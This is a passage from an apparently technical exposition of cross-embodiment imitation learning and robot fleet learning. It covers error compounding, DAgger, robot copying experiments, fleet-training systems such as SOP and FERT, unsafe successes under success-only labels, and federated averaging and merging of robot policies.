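In a third approach, engineers train one large neural network on recordings from many different robots instead of writing explicit rules for each body. They hope the network will learn what the robots have in common. Many robotics laboratories pooled their recordings in 2023 to create Open X-Embodiment, an early large dataset of this kind. The network is often a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

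A recording from one arm can help such a model learn what a mug looks like and where its handle is, which is useful to almost any robot with a gripper. Knowledge of how to move a particular arm transfers less well. Engineers can express all actions in a common form, such as the change in the gripper's position at each step, and leave the joint angles to separate software. They can also give the network a different output for each type of body. Either choice solves part of the correspondence problem in advance. The model has to learn the rest, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, which are harder to inspect than a C-LEARN rule or a list of joint limits.

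People could provide many demonstrations for robots, but human hands differ greatly from most grippers. In *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer*, Tang, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe this difference as a significant obstacle to learning from videos of people. They argue that existing methods are hard to extend because they depend on either paired datasets or hand-designed rewards.

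### Why small copying errors grow

Even with a good correspondence, a robot makes small mistakes. Behavioural cloning trains the learner only on situations that its teacher encountered. As *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains, a small error can take the learner into a state that the demonstrations did not include. There it is likely to make a larger error, which leads to still less familiar states. For example, a gripper that arrives a centimetre too far left may bump the mug and turn its handle away, and the recordings may not include a mug in that position.

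The possible cost depends strongly on the length of the task. Suppose the task has T steps, the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step, and every failed step costs 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation of a limit that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it is completely lost from then on, it fails at all T − t + 1 remaining steps, counting the current one. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up the results gives a total that, up to a constant factor, cannot exceed

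min(T, εT²)

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10. The sum itself is about 4.9, so a policy that is right 99.9% of the time can still lose about 5% of the task. Doubling the task's length raises εT² to 40. At 1,000 steps it is 1,000, which is the cost of failing at every step, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* finds similar growth in tasks with no fixed end, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. As in Tan's hunting experiment, γ sets how much later rewards count. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

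The learner can do better if an expert corrects it in the states it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger, in which the learner attempts the task and the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner visits. The learner adds these examples to its training data, retrains and tries again. Over several rounds, it collects examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

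*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that this replaces the limit's factor of T² with μT, provided that mistakes are recoverable. Here μ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit becomes 0.1 times μ. If a mistake never loses the robot more than three steps, the limit is 0.3, compared with 10 for plain cloning.

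Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, cannot be corrected. When one mistake can ruin the whole task, μ can be as large as T, and the advantage over behavioural cloning disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, a learner cannot improve on behavioural cloning even if it can query the expert throughout training.

Different bodies weaken these guarantees further. Even if the learner copies every command perfectly, its arm may enter states the teacher never visited, as the second arm did with the mug, so an error rate measured on the teacher's recordings is a poor guide to how the learner will perform. Corrections help only if the expert knows what the learner's body should do, which is one reason fleets often rely on people to provide them.

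### Copies of copies

A robot that learned a skill from another robot can teach it to a third. If each robot has to learn the skill by watching the one before it, and each copy preserves 95% of the previous one, about 60% of the original is left after ten copies (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and 36% after twenty. If the skill is instead sent as a file, such as a script or table, the tenth robot receives exactly what the first one had, including any faults.

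Even then, the calculation is too simple, because it assumes every copy loses the same share and ignores the possibility that some versions spread better than others. Winfield and Erbas, in *On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots*, found a much less regular pattern when physical robots imitated each other by sight. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots about 7 cm across, and did not let the robots send each other movement commands.

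In one experiment, a robot flashed its lights, drove a short pattern of straight lines and turns, and flashed again. A second robot watched through a low-resolution camera. It estimated the first robot's position from the location and apparent size of that robot's coloured skirt, fitted straight lines to those estimates, and converted the lines into its own motor commands. It could not see the turns directly, so it inferred them from changes in direction. The robots then swapped roles. All the robots in the experiment had the same type of body, so it left out the errors that different bodies would add.

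Winfield and Erbas scored each copy by comparing its turns, the lengths of its lines and the number of lines with the pattern it was copied from. The score for length, for example, is

Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in length) / (total length of the original)

Each copy's score was the average of three scores, and a perfect copy would receive 1. When two robots always repeated the pattern they had seen most recently, a square with 25 cm sides became badly distorted within a few copies, although it kept four sides.

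The best-known trial began with a triangle. The first copy had five lines instead of three, looked roughly like a figure of eight, and scored only 0.47. The next robot copied this new pattern with a score of 0.94. Both robots soon had several close versions of it in memory. Each robot chose at random from all the patterns in its memory, so it became more likely to choose a figure of eight, and that pattern came to dominate.

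Winfield and Erbas define an artificial tradition as a lasting difference in behaviour between groups of robots, traceable to common ancestors. The figure of eight had a traceable ancestry, but one pair of robots cannot establish a difference between groups. Repeat trials did not reproduce the pattern, which Winfield and Erbas expected because it depended on one poor copy followed by an accurate one.

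*On the Evolution of Behaviours Through Embodied Imitation*, by Erbas, Bull and Winfield, describes an experiment with four robots placed a metre apart. Two started with a triangular movement pattern and two with a square one, and the researchers varied how much the robots could remember. Robots that remembered only the latest pattern usually ended up with a much simpler one. In one typical run, a few missed turns eventually reduced all the patterns to a single forward move.

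With unlimited memory, one bad copy no longer erased what came before it. In another run, the triangle passed through three accurate copies and three poor ones. The robots could then copy the resulting pattern very reliably, with each later copy scoring above 0.94. This family of patterns averaged about 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the whole run. Groups of closely related patterns formed in all ten runs with unlimited memory.

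In *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, Winfield and Blackmore (2021) report that a limited memory produced the most stable behaviour. In one experiment, four robots each kept only their five most recent patterns, and 12 of the 20 patterns they held at the end were closely related descendants of a triangle. Winfield and Blackmore suggest that forgetting may help behaviours persist.

They also describe experiments in which robots combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Copying a more experienced robot made learning faster, as expected, but errors in the copying sometimes made it faster still. These robots could try out what they had copied and learn from the rewards. The robots that drove triangles and squares had no task, so they had no rewards to test their copies against.

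The robots' patterns survived partly by chance and partly because they were easy to copy. Erbas and colleagues found that short moves were especially likely to disappear, since a robot could miss them through a small error in perception. In a useful skill, a short move might be the pause before a robot hands someone a knife. A chain of robots could lose that pause in one poor copy and then pass on the rest almost perfectly. Comparing each robot only with its immediate teacher would reveal the loss only at that step, so detecting it further down the chain would require a comparison with the original lesson.

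## Pooling the experience of many robots into one policy

The e-pucks that copied each other's movements could learn only from robots they had watched. Robots connected to a server can learn from attempts they never saw, because the server trains a single policy on the episodes of the whole fleet. The process runs in a loop:

1. Every robot runs a copy of the same policy and records its episodes.
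2. A person or a program labels each episode, usually just as a success or a failure.
3. The robots upload the labelled episodes to a common store.
4. A training program draws examples from the store and updates the policy.
5. The robots download the new version and start recording again.

A robot in one shop may therefore change its grip on a bottle because a robot in another shop dropped one. Tan's hunters and RoboEarth's soccer robots shared tables of values in much the same way. A neural network can also handle camera images, which are too varied to list in a table.

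### Google's shared experience

*How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes three early versions of the loop, all with physical arms at Google and its sister companies. In one, each arm had a copy of a neural network that estimated the value of an action in a given situation, as the entries in Tan's table did. Software added random noise to the chosen actions, so some attempts turned out better than usual and others worse. The server collected the actions and outcomes from all the arms and trained the network on both good and bad attempts. Each arm copied the updated network at regular intervals. After a few hours of practice, the arms could reach for targets and open a door.

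In another experiment, the arms pushed household objects around a bin at random. The researchers used the pooled recordings to train one model to predict what the camera would see after a given push. A user could then click on an object and a destination, and the arm used the model's predictions to choose its pushes.

In the remaining experiment, a human instructor first guided each arm by hand to open its own door, and the arms then improved a shared policy by trial and error. As they got better, the instructor moved the doors into harder positions. After a couple of hours, the policy could open a door with a handle that none of the arms had seen before. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the variety of doors, which no single arm would have encountered on its own. However, they give no success rates and no results for an arm that practised alone, so the article doesn't establish how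 much the sharing contributed. They also point out that an engineer still had to specify in detail what the robots should achieve.

### Updates while the robots work

Newer fleets start from a vision-language-action model that can already perform many tasks to some degree. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Scalable Online Post-training, a system for improving such a model while the robots are working. AGIBOT, a robot maker in Shanghai, developed the system and measured the results below on its own robots.

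The main test used ten two-armed robots with one shared policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. Each robot uploaded its recording at the end of an episode. The server took a third of its training examples from each task and mixed the new episodes with stored human demonstrations. The worse the policy fitted the new episodes, the larger the share of them the server used, between 20% and 80% of the examples. Human demonstrations made up the rest.

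The server published an update every 25 training steps. A robot could usually fetch it within seconds or tens of seconds, but switched to it only between episodes so that each recording came from a single policy.

SOP can work with different learning algorithms. The best results came from HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The person's corrections become training examples for the whole fleet. After three hours of training, the shared policy succeeded in 94% of grocery trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials.

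Pan and colleagues also varied the number of robots, but only on the grocery task. After three hours, the policy reached 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. Reaching 80% took 174 minutes with one robot, 127 with two and 72 with four. Four robots were therefore 2.4 times as fast as one. Pan and colleagues call this speed-up nearly linear, though a linear one would have been fourfold.

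Experience from the robots' own attempts improved performance more than extra demonstrations did. In a test that began with a less thoroughly trained model, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The comparison somewhat overstates SOP's advantage, because three hours with four robots amounts to twelve robot-hours, and people were supervising. Still, a gap this large is consistent with the reasoning behind DAgger.

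AGIBOT (2026) also says in its announcement of SOP that its robots succeeded less often when moved to unfamiliar surroundings, but that their performance recovered after a few hours of training. It gives no success rates for this test, the one closest to how customers would use the robots.

HG-DAgger needs people ready to take over, and as the fleet grows it becomes hard to decide which robots they should watch. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more on reinforcement learning, with occasional human interventions. Sixteen AGIBOT robots practised eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea, and their shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%. The reward was 1 if an episode ended successfully and 0 otherwise, so the learning algorithm had to infer from this single number which movements had been useful in a task lasting up to five minutes.

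### How failures can select better examples

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues from Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and Infinigence AI removed human corrections from the later part of training. To produce the starting policy, people demonstrated each of five tasks and then corrected the robots with HG-DAgger. After that, operators only watched for safety, reset the scene after each attempt and labelled the attempt as a success or a failure.

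Yu and colleagues' method, *failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning* (FERT), puts successful episodes into a common store and trains the policy to reproduce their actions, as in behavioural cloning. It uses each failed episode to find successful ones that passed through a similar situation, but never copies the failed episode's actions.

When an episode fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends about a third of a second before the recording does, because the last frames may show only the aftermath, such as a dropped screw on the table. The software converts every frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and joint positions. It then compares the clip with every stored successful episode and finds the stretch of each that differs least from the clip on average. The successful robot may have moved at a different speed, so the comparison can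 advance by one or two frames at a time. The software keeps the ten closest stretches, each from a different episode, and adds one second of movement before and after each.

If a robot fails to insert a charging plug into a power strip, the search should return stretches in which that robot or another one inserted the plug correctly. The policy then trains more often on those stretches.

For training, the software divides the episodes into chunks of 30 actions, about one second of movement. Each chunk has a weight, and the chance that the training program draws it is proportional to that weight. After every search, the weight changes as follows:

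new weight = ρ × old weight + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the chunk that lies within a retrieved stretch. The retention factor ρ is the fraction of the old weight that remains, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.88. If a chunk has a weight of 1 and lies entirely within a retrieved stretch, its weight rises to 0.88 × 1 + 1 = 1.88. If only half of it lies within the stretch, its weight rises to 1.38. With no overlap, its weight falls to 0.88, so a fully retrieved chunk becomes about 2.1 times as likely to appear in training as one that was not retrieved.

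In the study, new chunks started at a weight of 0.5, so one full retrieval raised them to 1.44. A chunk's weight halves after five or six consecutive searches that miss it. A chunk that every search retrieves approaches a weight of 1 / (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. The policy therefore keeps training on a step while robots are still failing at it, then gradually trains on it less.

Yu and colleagues give a simplified mathematical argument for this emphasis. Suppose a task consists of independent stages, and the robot fails at stage k with probability φₖ. Its chance of completing the task is the product of the terms (1 − φₖ). In this model, the immediate benefit of training on a successful example of stage k is proportional to φₖ². If the robot fails 30% of the time at one stage and 10% of the time at another, a successful example of the harder stage has nine times the immediate benefit. The argument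 assumes that the search favors stages where failures are more common, so it isn't evidence that the search does this.

### Results on robots outside the fleet

The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, connecting a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories into a box. Yu and colleagues tested each policy on two robots that had not contributed to its training data, with 60 trials on each. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with the number of training robots in brackets. The last column gives the results of six people who operated the robots remotely.

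| Task | Starting policy | FERT, smallest fleet | FERT, largest fleet | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3 | 96.7 (4) | 99.2 (16) | 90.8 |
| Clothes folding | 85.8 | 83.3 (4) | 98.3 (16) | 82.5 |
| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 (2) | 97.5 (16) | 71.7 |
| Stool assembly | 81.7 | 75.0 (8) | 93.3 (32) | 83.3 |
| Phone packaging | 79.2 | 50.8 (4) | 98.3 (96) | 75.0 |

With the largest fleets, the mean success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Flower arrangement had just one more success in 120 trials, but failures in phone packaging fell from 25 to 2. The test robots were not used in training, so the policy had evidently learned more than the quirks of individual machines. However, they were the same model as the training robots, so the experiment did not test whether the policy would work on robots with different bodies.

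The policies also outperformed the human operators on every task, but the operators had to work through the robot's arms, so the comparison is a poor measure of how well people handle phones and boxes with their own hands. The operators' individual success rates for packaging ranged from 25% to 95%.

Yu and colleagues compared FERT with two other ways of improving the same starting policies, and FERT did better on every task. But one alternative, RLT, trained on a single robot and used only about 40 complete episodes for phone packaging, while the FERT fleet completed 9,834 episodes in one day. The comparison supports the combination of a large fleet and its training method, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

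The effect of fleet size is similarly ambiguous. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet supplied more data as well as data from more machines. At phone packaging, sixteen robots reached 86.7% and ninety-six did better, but sixteen robots working six times as long might have closed some of that gap.

### When pooling makes every robot worse

The smallest fleets made their policies worse on all five tasks. The drops for flower arrangement and clothes folding were only two and three trials out of 120, which could easily be chance. With eight robots, two tasks fell further below their starting policies: stool assembly went from 81.7% to 75.0% and phone packaging from 79.2% to 70.8%. These drops of eight and ten trials could still be partly chance, but some losses with even smaller fleets were too large to be explained that way. Phone charging fell by 20 percentage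 points with two robots, and phone packaging by 28 with four.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to find good matches for its failures. If no robot has yet recovered from a particular mistake, the search can only return the closest stored example, and the policy trains on something that may not help.

Human corrections could also make a policy worse when they came from too narrow a source. Training with HG-DAgger on corrections from a single robot cut the success rate at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Using more robots usually helped, but success at stool assembly reached 80.0% with eight robots and fell back to 63.3% with sixteen, possibly because the operators could no longer supervise so many robots properly.

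The details of FERT mattered a great deal too. Yu and colleagues varied one setting at a time for phone packaging with 16 robots:

| Version of the method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2 |
| Full method | 86.7 |
| All stored successes equally likely, no search | 64.2 |
| No extra second before and after each match | 57.5 |
| Retention of 0.8 instead of 0.88 | 70.8 |
| Retention of 0.95 instead of 0.88 | 82.5 |
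| New policy to the robots every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0 |
| New policy to the robots every 1,500 training steps instead of 500 | 80.0 |

Searching for relevant examples improved the result by 22.5 percentage points. Without the search, the policy ended up 15 points below its starting level, even though it trained only on successful episodes. The experiment suggests that a fleet can lose ability by imitating its own successes, which is surprising because the mathematical argument implies that copying successes at random should also help. However, the proof covers only one very small update based on the current policy's successes, whereas a real training run makes thousands of updates and also uses episodes from older versions.

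In a shared loop, such a loss reaches every robot that downloads the update, including those that were performing well. This is close to negative transfer. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues describe a performance test that an update must pass before the robots start using it. Yu and colleagues measured the drops afterwards, in dedicated trials.

### Commands that arrive after a restart

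In the 96-robot run, the policy ran on servers in a data centre, which received camera images from each robot and sent back its next movements. The robots worked independently to avoid waiting for one another. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as many episodes if every update had waited for one episode from each robot.

With so many robots, faults were common. The run lasted just under seven hours, excluding the lunch break, and had 30 faults on 22 robots. A new fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, sometimes affecting several robots at once. The control system restarted the affected robot's software and left the others running, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults.

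These restarts can corrupt the data. Suppose a robot's control program crashes just after sending an image to the server. By the time the server has computed the next movement and its reply arrives, a new program is controlling the robot and an operator has reset the scene. If the new program carries out the command, the robot makes a movement that was computed for the old scene.

The record could also be wrong, because the new program might store the old command next to its own latest image, as though the policy had chosen that movement in response. As Yu and colleagues point out, neither mistake would trigger an error message, so the policy would learn from the false pair without anyone noticing. If the robot completed the task anyway, the false pair would even be stored with the successes.

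The system prevents this by giving every control program a new identity when it starts, even if it takes over a robot from an earlier program. The program attaches this identity to each image it sends, along with the episode and step numbers. The server returns the same information with its reply and adds the version of the policy it used. If the reply carries the earlier program's identity, the new program discards it.

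The system also keeps an unfinished episode at the robot until an operator has labelled it. If the control program crashes, the incomplete recording is lost, so nobody has to remove half an episode from the training data. If a program stops responding, the system shuts it down permanently, because a slow program that resumed later could send data alongside its replacement.

Tags like these show where a record came from and whether its parts belong together. They do not prevent wrong labels, or correct labels that leave out something important.

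### What a success label leaves out

FERT's stated aim is to maximise the probability that an episode is labelled a "success". Suppose one robot presses a phone into its box so hard that the screen flexes, but the phone ends up in the right place. If the operator labels the episode a success, the robot's movements enter the store and the policy may copy them. The next update would then spread the excessive force to every robot in the fleet, which is one way a common-cause failure can begin. This is an inference from how the method works, and Yu and colleagues report no case of it.

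Repeated training could make such a habit more common. Suppose the policy inserts a plug gently half the time and forcefully the other half. Gentle attempts succeed 80% of the time and forceful ones 95% of the time, but force occasionally cracks the socket. Forceful insertions then make up 54% of the successes. If each round of training reproduced the mix of movements in the latest successes, the share of forceful insertions would grow to 70% after five rounds and 85% after ten.

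FERT might speed this up because it concentrates on the steps where robots most often fail, which are likely to be the same steps where force or haste helps a robot succeed. Yu and colleagues also left the original human demonstrations and corrections out of the store, whereas SOP always takes at least a fifth of its examples from demonstrations. The store drops old episodes as new ones arrive, so the policy eventually learns from the successes of earlier policies that themselves learned from successes. A movement survives this process if it leads to the right label, much as the e-pucks' patterns survived if they were easy to copy.

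The rules for the evaluation trials covered some kinds of damage. A trial failed if the robot knocked over the vase or moved it by more than two centimetres, or if it poked the table while assembling the stool. The rules for phone packaging, however, covered only the order of the steps, the number of attempts, idle time and the final position of the contents. In most tasks, a robot also failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds. If operators also applied this rule during training, a robot that waited for someone to move a hand out of the way could have received the same label as one that dropped the phone.

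Human corrections can convey some of what these labels omit. With HG-DAgger, an operator who sees a dangerous movement can take over, and the safer movement becomes a training example. In the FERT stage, an operator could presumably stop the robot and label the episode a failure, but could not show it a safer movement. Replacing corrections with labels saves people a lot of work, but it also removes one way for their judgement about safety to shape the policy.

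The reinforcement learning in *Learning While Deploying* has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues reward only success, so gentle and rough movements that finish the task at the same moment receive the same reward. If the algorithm also gives later rewards less weight, as many do, a rough movement that saves time will be rated higher than a slower, gentle one.

### How often successful robots behave unsafely

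Several recent benchmarks measure success and safety separately, though they test individual policies rather than fleets. *SafeStage* (2026) calls an episode an "unsafe success" when the robot follows the instruction but behaves unsafely. The term includes cases where a hazard remains after the task appears complete, which an operator who checks only an object's final position could miss.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests in simulation whether a robot applies too much force, disturbs nearby objects, loses its grip on what it is carrying or touches its own body. On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes broke at least one safety rule.

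AGIBOT's robots may not behave like this, since their tasks and policies differ and a broken rule may mean a light bump rather than a broken plate. But if 40% of a fleet's successful episodes did contain a violation, and the data store accepted every success, the policy would be trained to imitate those episodes too.

*OopsieVerse* (2026) also finds a consistent gap in simulation between how often a model completes a task and how often it does so without causing damage. It tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from the chip maker NVIDIA, on household tasks. Even where GR00T usually completed the task, it often damaged something.

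### Adding safety to the loop

A fleet could record a second label for each episode, called a cost, which might be 1 if the robot broke a safety rule and 0 if it did not, or might grow with the severity of the violation. *Constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a chosen limit. A method such as FERT could use the label more simply by storing only successful episodes with a cost of 0.

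*SafeMIL* (2025) tests a related idea for imitation learning. It trains on unlabelled recordings, some of which break a safety limit, and a separate set marked as undesirable. Ordinary behavioural cloning copied the unsafe behaviour along with the rest and incurred higher safety penalties. *SafeMIL* uses the bad examples to recognise similar behaviour in the unlabelled data and learn a safer policy. In some simulated tasks, its safety came close to that of constrained reinforcement learning, though in one navigation task another method kept to the limit better. The study did not involve a fleet, but a fleet poses a similar problem because it produces far more recordings than anyone can check for safety.

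In a case study in *SafeVLA-Bench*, further training based on its safety measures improved a policy. Safety labels are easy to produce in a simulator, which can measure every contact, but a person watching a physical robot may not be able to tell a firm push from a harmful one. Force sensors could help, and *RoboPRO* (2026) shows what an automatic rule might look like. It reports a collision rate next to the success rate, and a stricter "hard success rate" that combines the two. The events it treats as hazardous include sustained contact with fixed furniture at a force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour.

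More detailed labels for physical robots are also becoming available. In September 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced a public dataset of 11,430 recordings from 14 industrial and household tasks. By the company's count, annotators or software marked 5,795 stretches when the robot was in an error state, 26,493 disturbances and 10,684 human interventions. A training program could use these labels to leave out the bad parts of an otherwise successful episode. AGIBOT mentions risk warnings as another possible use, but a robot can endanger a person without making any error in its task.

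Stricter labels would leave fewer usable examples. If 40% of successful episodes failed the safety check, a fleet of 96 robots would supply about as many as an unfiltered fleet of 58. The loss could be more serious for a fleet of eight, since small fleets in the 96-robot study already seemed to have too few successes to learn from. The operators of such a fleet would have to collect data for longer or accept a less capable policy, and they would have no reason to do either if they measured only the success rate.

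## Combining and passing on trained models

AGIBOT's robots upload every labelled episode so that a server can train one policy on all of them. Robots can also keep their recordings, train on them locally and send only the resulting model parameters.

One reason to share trained models instead of recordings is privacy. The recordings used to adapt a robot often come from people's homes, and *FedVLA* (2025) warns that they frequently expose sensitive information. Another reason is bandwidth. According to *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a fleet transfers terabytes a day if it pools its recordings, but only megabytes if it shares trained policies. The robots can also train at the same time instead of waiting for one central computer to process everyone's data.

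The saving is smaller for large models. A full copy of π0.5, a recent vision-language-action model, takes up 7.24 GB (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*). A robot that sent it in each of 100 training rounds would upload 724 GB. Engineers can reduce the upload with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of corrections to them. For π0.5, the corrections took up 0.24 GB.

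Keeping the recordings on the robot also makes them harder to check. If a robot learns to press phones too hard into their boxes, the server receives billions of numbers but no video of the mistake. The recordings may also lack the written instructions that a vision-language-action model needs. *ForgeVLA* (2026) has each robot infer the missing instruction from a fixed list, and nobody running the server would see if it chose wrongly.

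### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced *federated learning* for mobile devices. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds. For a fleet of robots, each round would go as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to every robot.
2. Each robot trains its copy on its own recordings for a fixed number of steps.
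3. Each robot returns its trained model and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the models, and the result becomes the current model.

The average gives more weight to robots with more examples:

θ = Σ (nₖ / n) θₖ, for k = 1 to K

Here θₖ stands for the parameters from robot k, and θ stands for those of the new shared model. Robot k has nₖ examples, and n is the total for all K robots. The server applies the formula to each parameter separately. If a parameter is 2.0 on a robot with 300 examples and 6.0 on a robot with 100, the new value is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 6.0 = 3.0.

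McMahan and colleagues' averaging method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a standard method that combines the devices' results after every training step. Each model's weight in the average depends only on the number of examples it was trained on, so a robot with many poor recordings has more influence than one with a few good ones. A corrupted model also shifts the mean, so some servers use averages less sensitive to outliers.

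### Why an average can erase a skill

Averaging can fail even when all the models are equally good. Take two tiny networks that both compute f(x) = x. Each has two hidden units, which use the function relu(z): it returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both networks compute

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

but they store the two units in opposite order:

| Network | Unit 1, input weight | Unit 1, output weight | Unit 2, input weight | Unit 2, output weight |
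|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a gripper still has to move x centimetres to the right. When x = 3, models A and B both correctly command a movement of 3 cm, but a model made by averaging their parameters commands no movement for any value of x.

The order of a network's hidden units doesn't affect what it computes, so training can settle on any order. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Federated averaging reduces mismatches between the robots' networks because all the robots restart from the same model in every round, so their units usually stay in corresponding places. Policies that began training from different random values have no common order.

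### Lining up the units

A merging program can solve the small example by swapping B's two units before it averages. B then has the same weights as A, and so does the average. For larger networks, the program has to search for a good match. Wang and colleagues describe one method, Git Re-Basin, in which the program picks one network, averages the others, and reorders the picked network's units, layer by layer, to match that average as closely as possible. It repeats this with the other networks until the orders stop changing.

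Wang and colleagues developed Fleet-Merge, a version for policies with memory. In these policies, a layer's values at one moment feed into the same layer at the next. If the matrix P reorders a layer's units, the layer's feedback weights W must therefore become PWP⁻¹, so that each unit both sends and receives values in its new position.

Fleet-Merge first averages all the robots' policies into a common reference. Then, for each robot in a selected group, it searches for an ordering of the policy's units that lets blends of that policy and the reference imitate the robot's own recordings well. A unit can partially match several others during the search, but the program must match each unit to exactly one other before it averages the policies again. The robots never need to exchange recordings.

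Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, including the 50 manipulation tasks of the Meta-World benchmark and a new set in which robots used wrenches, hammers, spatulas and knives. They report that it outperformed the alternatives by more than 50%, and that repeated merging produced one policy for all 50 Meta-World tasks. Performance declined only gradually when the robots merged less often. Merging required less communication than training on pooled recordings, but the resulting policies were somewhat less skilled. They also demonstrated a merged policy on a physical robot, but the comparisons come from simulation.

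### Robots that differ in their calibration

Large robot models usually start from the same pretrained parameters, so their units are already roughly aligned. Duan and colleagues tested whether this alignment is enough for federated averaging to work. In simulation, they divided 40 tasks among eight training sites and compared the averaged policy with one trained on all the data in one place. They then repeated the comparison with π0.5 on physical robots, using cheap and widely used SO-101 arms to stack coloured cubes at two or three sites.

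| Test | Success with pooled data (%) | Success with federated averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 96.75 | 91.0 |
| Simulation, SmolVLA | 90.0 | 75.25 |
| Physical arms, two sites | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| Physical arms, three sites | 67.8 | 43.3 |

Duan and colleagues attribute the differences in simulation to pretraining. π0.5 had learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data and needed only small changes, while SmolVLA had learned from about 100 hours. Training at each site had to change SmolVLA much more, and the resulting models no longer averaged well. SmolVLA is also about a seventh the size of the other two, so pretraining may not be the whole explanation. Two averaging methods designed for sites with different data did no better than the plain mean when Duan and colleagues tried them on π0.5.

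On the physical arms, π0.5 lost its advantage. The sites all used the same model of arm, but their calibration, camera positions and operator habits differed. At two of the sites, the recorded targets for the wrist's rotation didn't overlap and were about 102 degrees apart. Averaging policies trained on such different data may produce a policy that suits neither arm. The federated policy typically reached the correct cube but couldn't grasp it firmly or stack it precisely, which fits this explanation.

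Averaging also helped when Duan and colleagues swapped the positions of objects in the simulated tasks. The federated π0.5 succeeded 43.25% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the policy trained on pooled data. They suggest that each site's model memorised where its own objects stood, and that averaging cancelled out these positions because they differed between sites. Averaging might also weaken an error learned by a single robot, but an error common to most of the fleet would survive.

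Each site can also share only part of its model and keep the rest private. This raised SmolVLA's success rate to 85.75% on each site's own tasks. But the shared part had never worked without a site's private part. The server's model scored 0% in every configuration Duan and colleagues evaluated, so a new robot could not download it and start work.

### Merging specialists

*Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with merging specialists, which are policies trained from the same base model on one task each. A robot model converts physical movements into internal numbers and back, and training on a task can change this conversion. Suppose one specialist represents a 10 cm movement as 1 and multiplies it by 10 at the output, while another represents it as 10 and multiplies it by 1. Both produce a 10 cm movement, but averaging them makes the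 internal value and the multiplier both 5.5, so the merged model moves the robot about 30 cm.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the conversion fixed while each specialist trained. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, this raised the average success rate of four merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%. In one scene, the robot's base drifted 54 cm under a merged policy without the fixed conversion, but stayed within 0.1 cm of its starting point when the conversion was fixed.

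The merged policies still did worse than the specialists, which averaged 65.6%, because updates for one task interfered with another. The full method, PolicyWeave, reduces this interference by merging only the specialists that seem relevant. It selects them at the start of an episode by measuring how strongly each specialist's parameters respond to the first camera image and the instruction. This raised success to 64.7%. After each specialist had practised its own task with reinforcement learning, success rose to 74.1%, compared with 60.7% for a single policy that practised all the tasks together.

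On a set of ten longer tasks, PolicyWeave selected an average of 1.076 specialists, so it usually ran one specialist and merged nothing. In a test with a physical Piper arm and four tasks, it succeeded in 67.5% of trials, compared with 42.5% for a policy trained on all four tasks from the same kind of base model. These results support training specialists separately, but they are weaker evidence for combining several specialists' parameters into one policy.

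*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in merging a robot model with the vision-language model it came from. Blending all the parameters in equal proportions gave a poor compromise between understanding language and controlling the robot.

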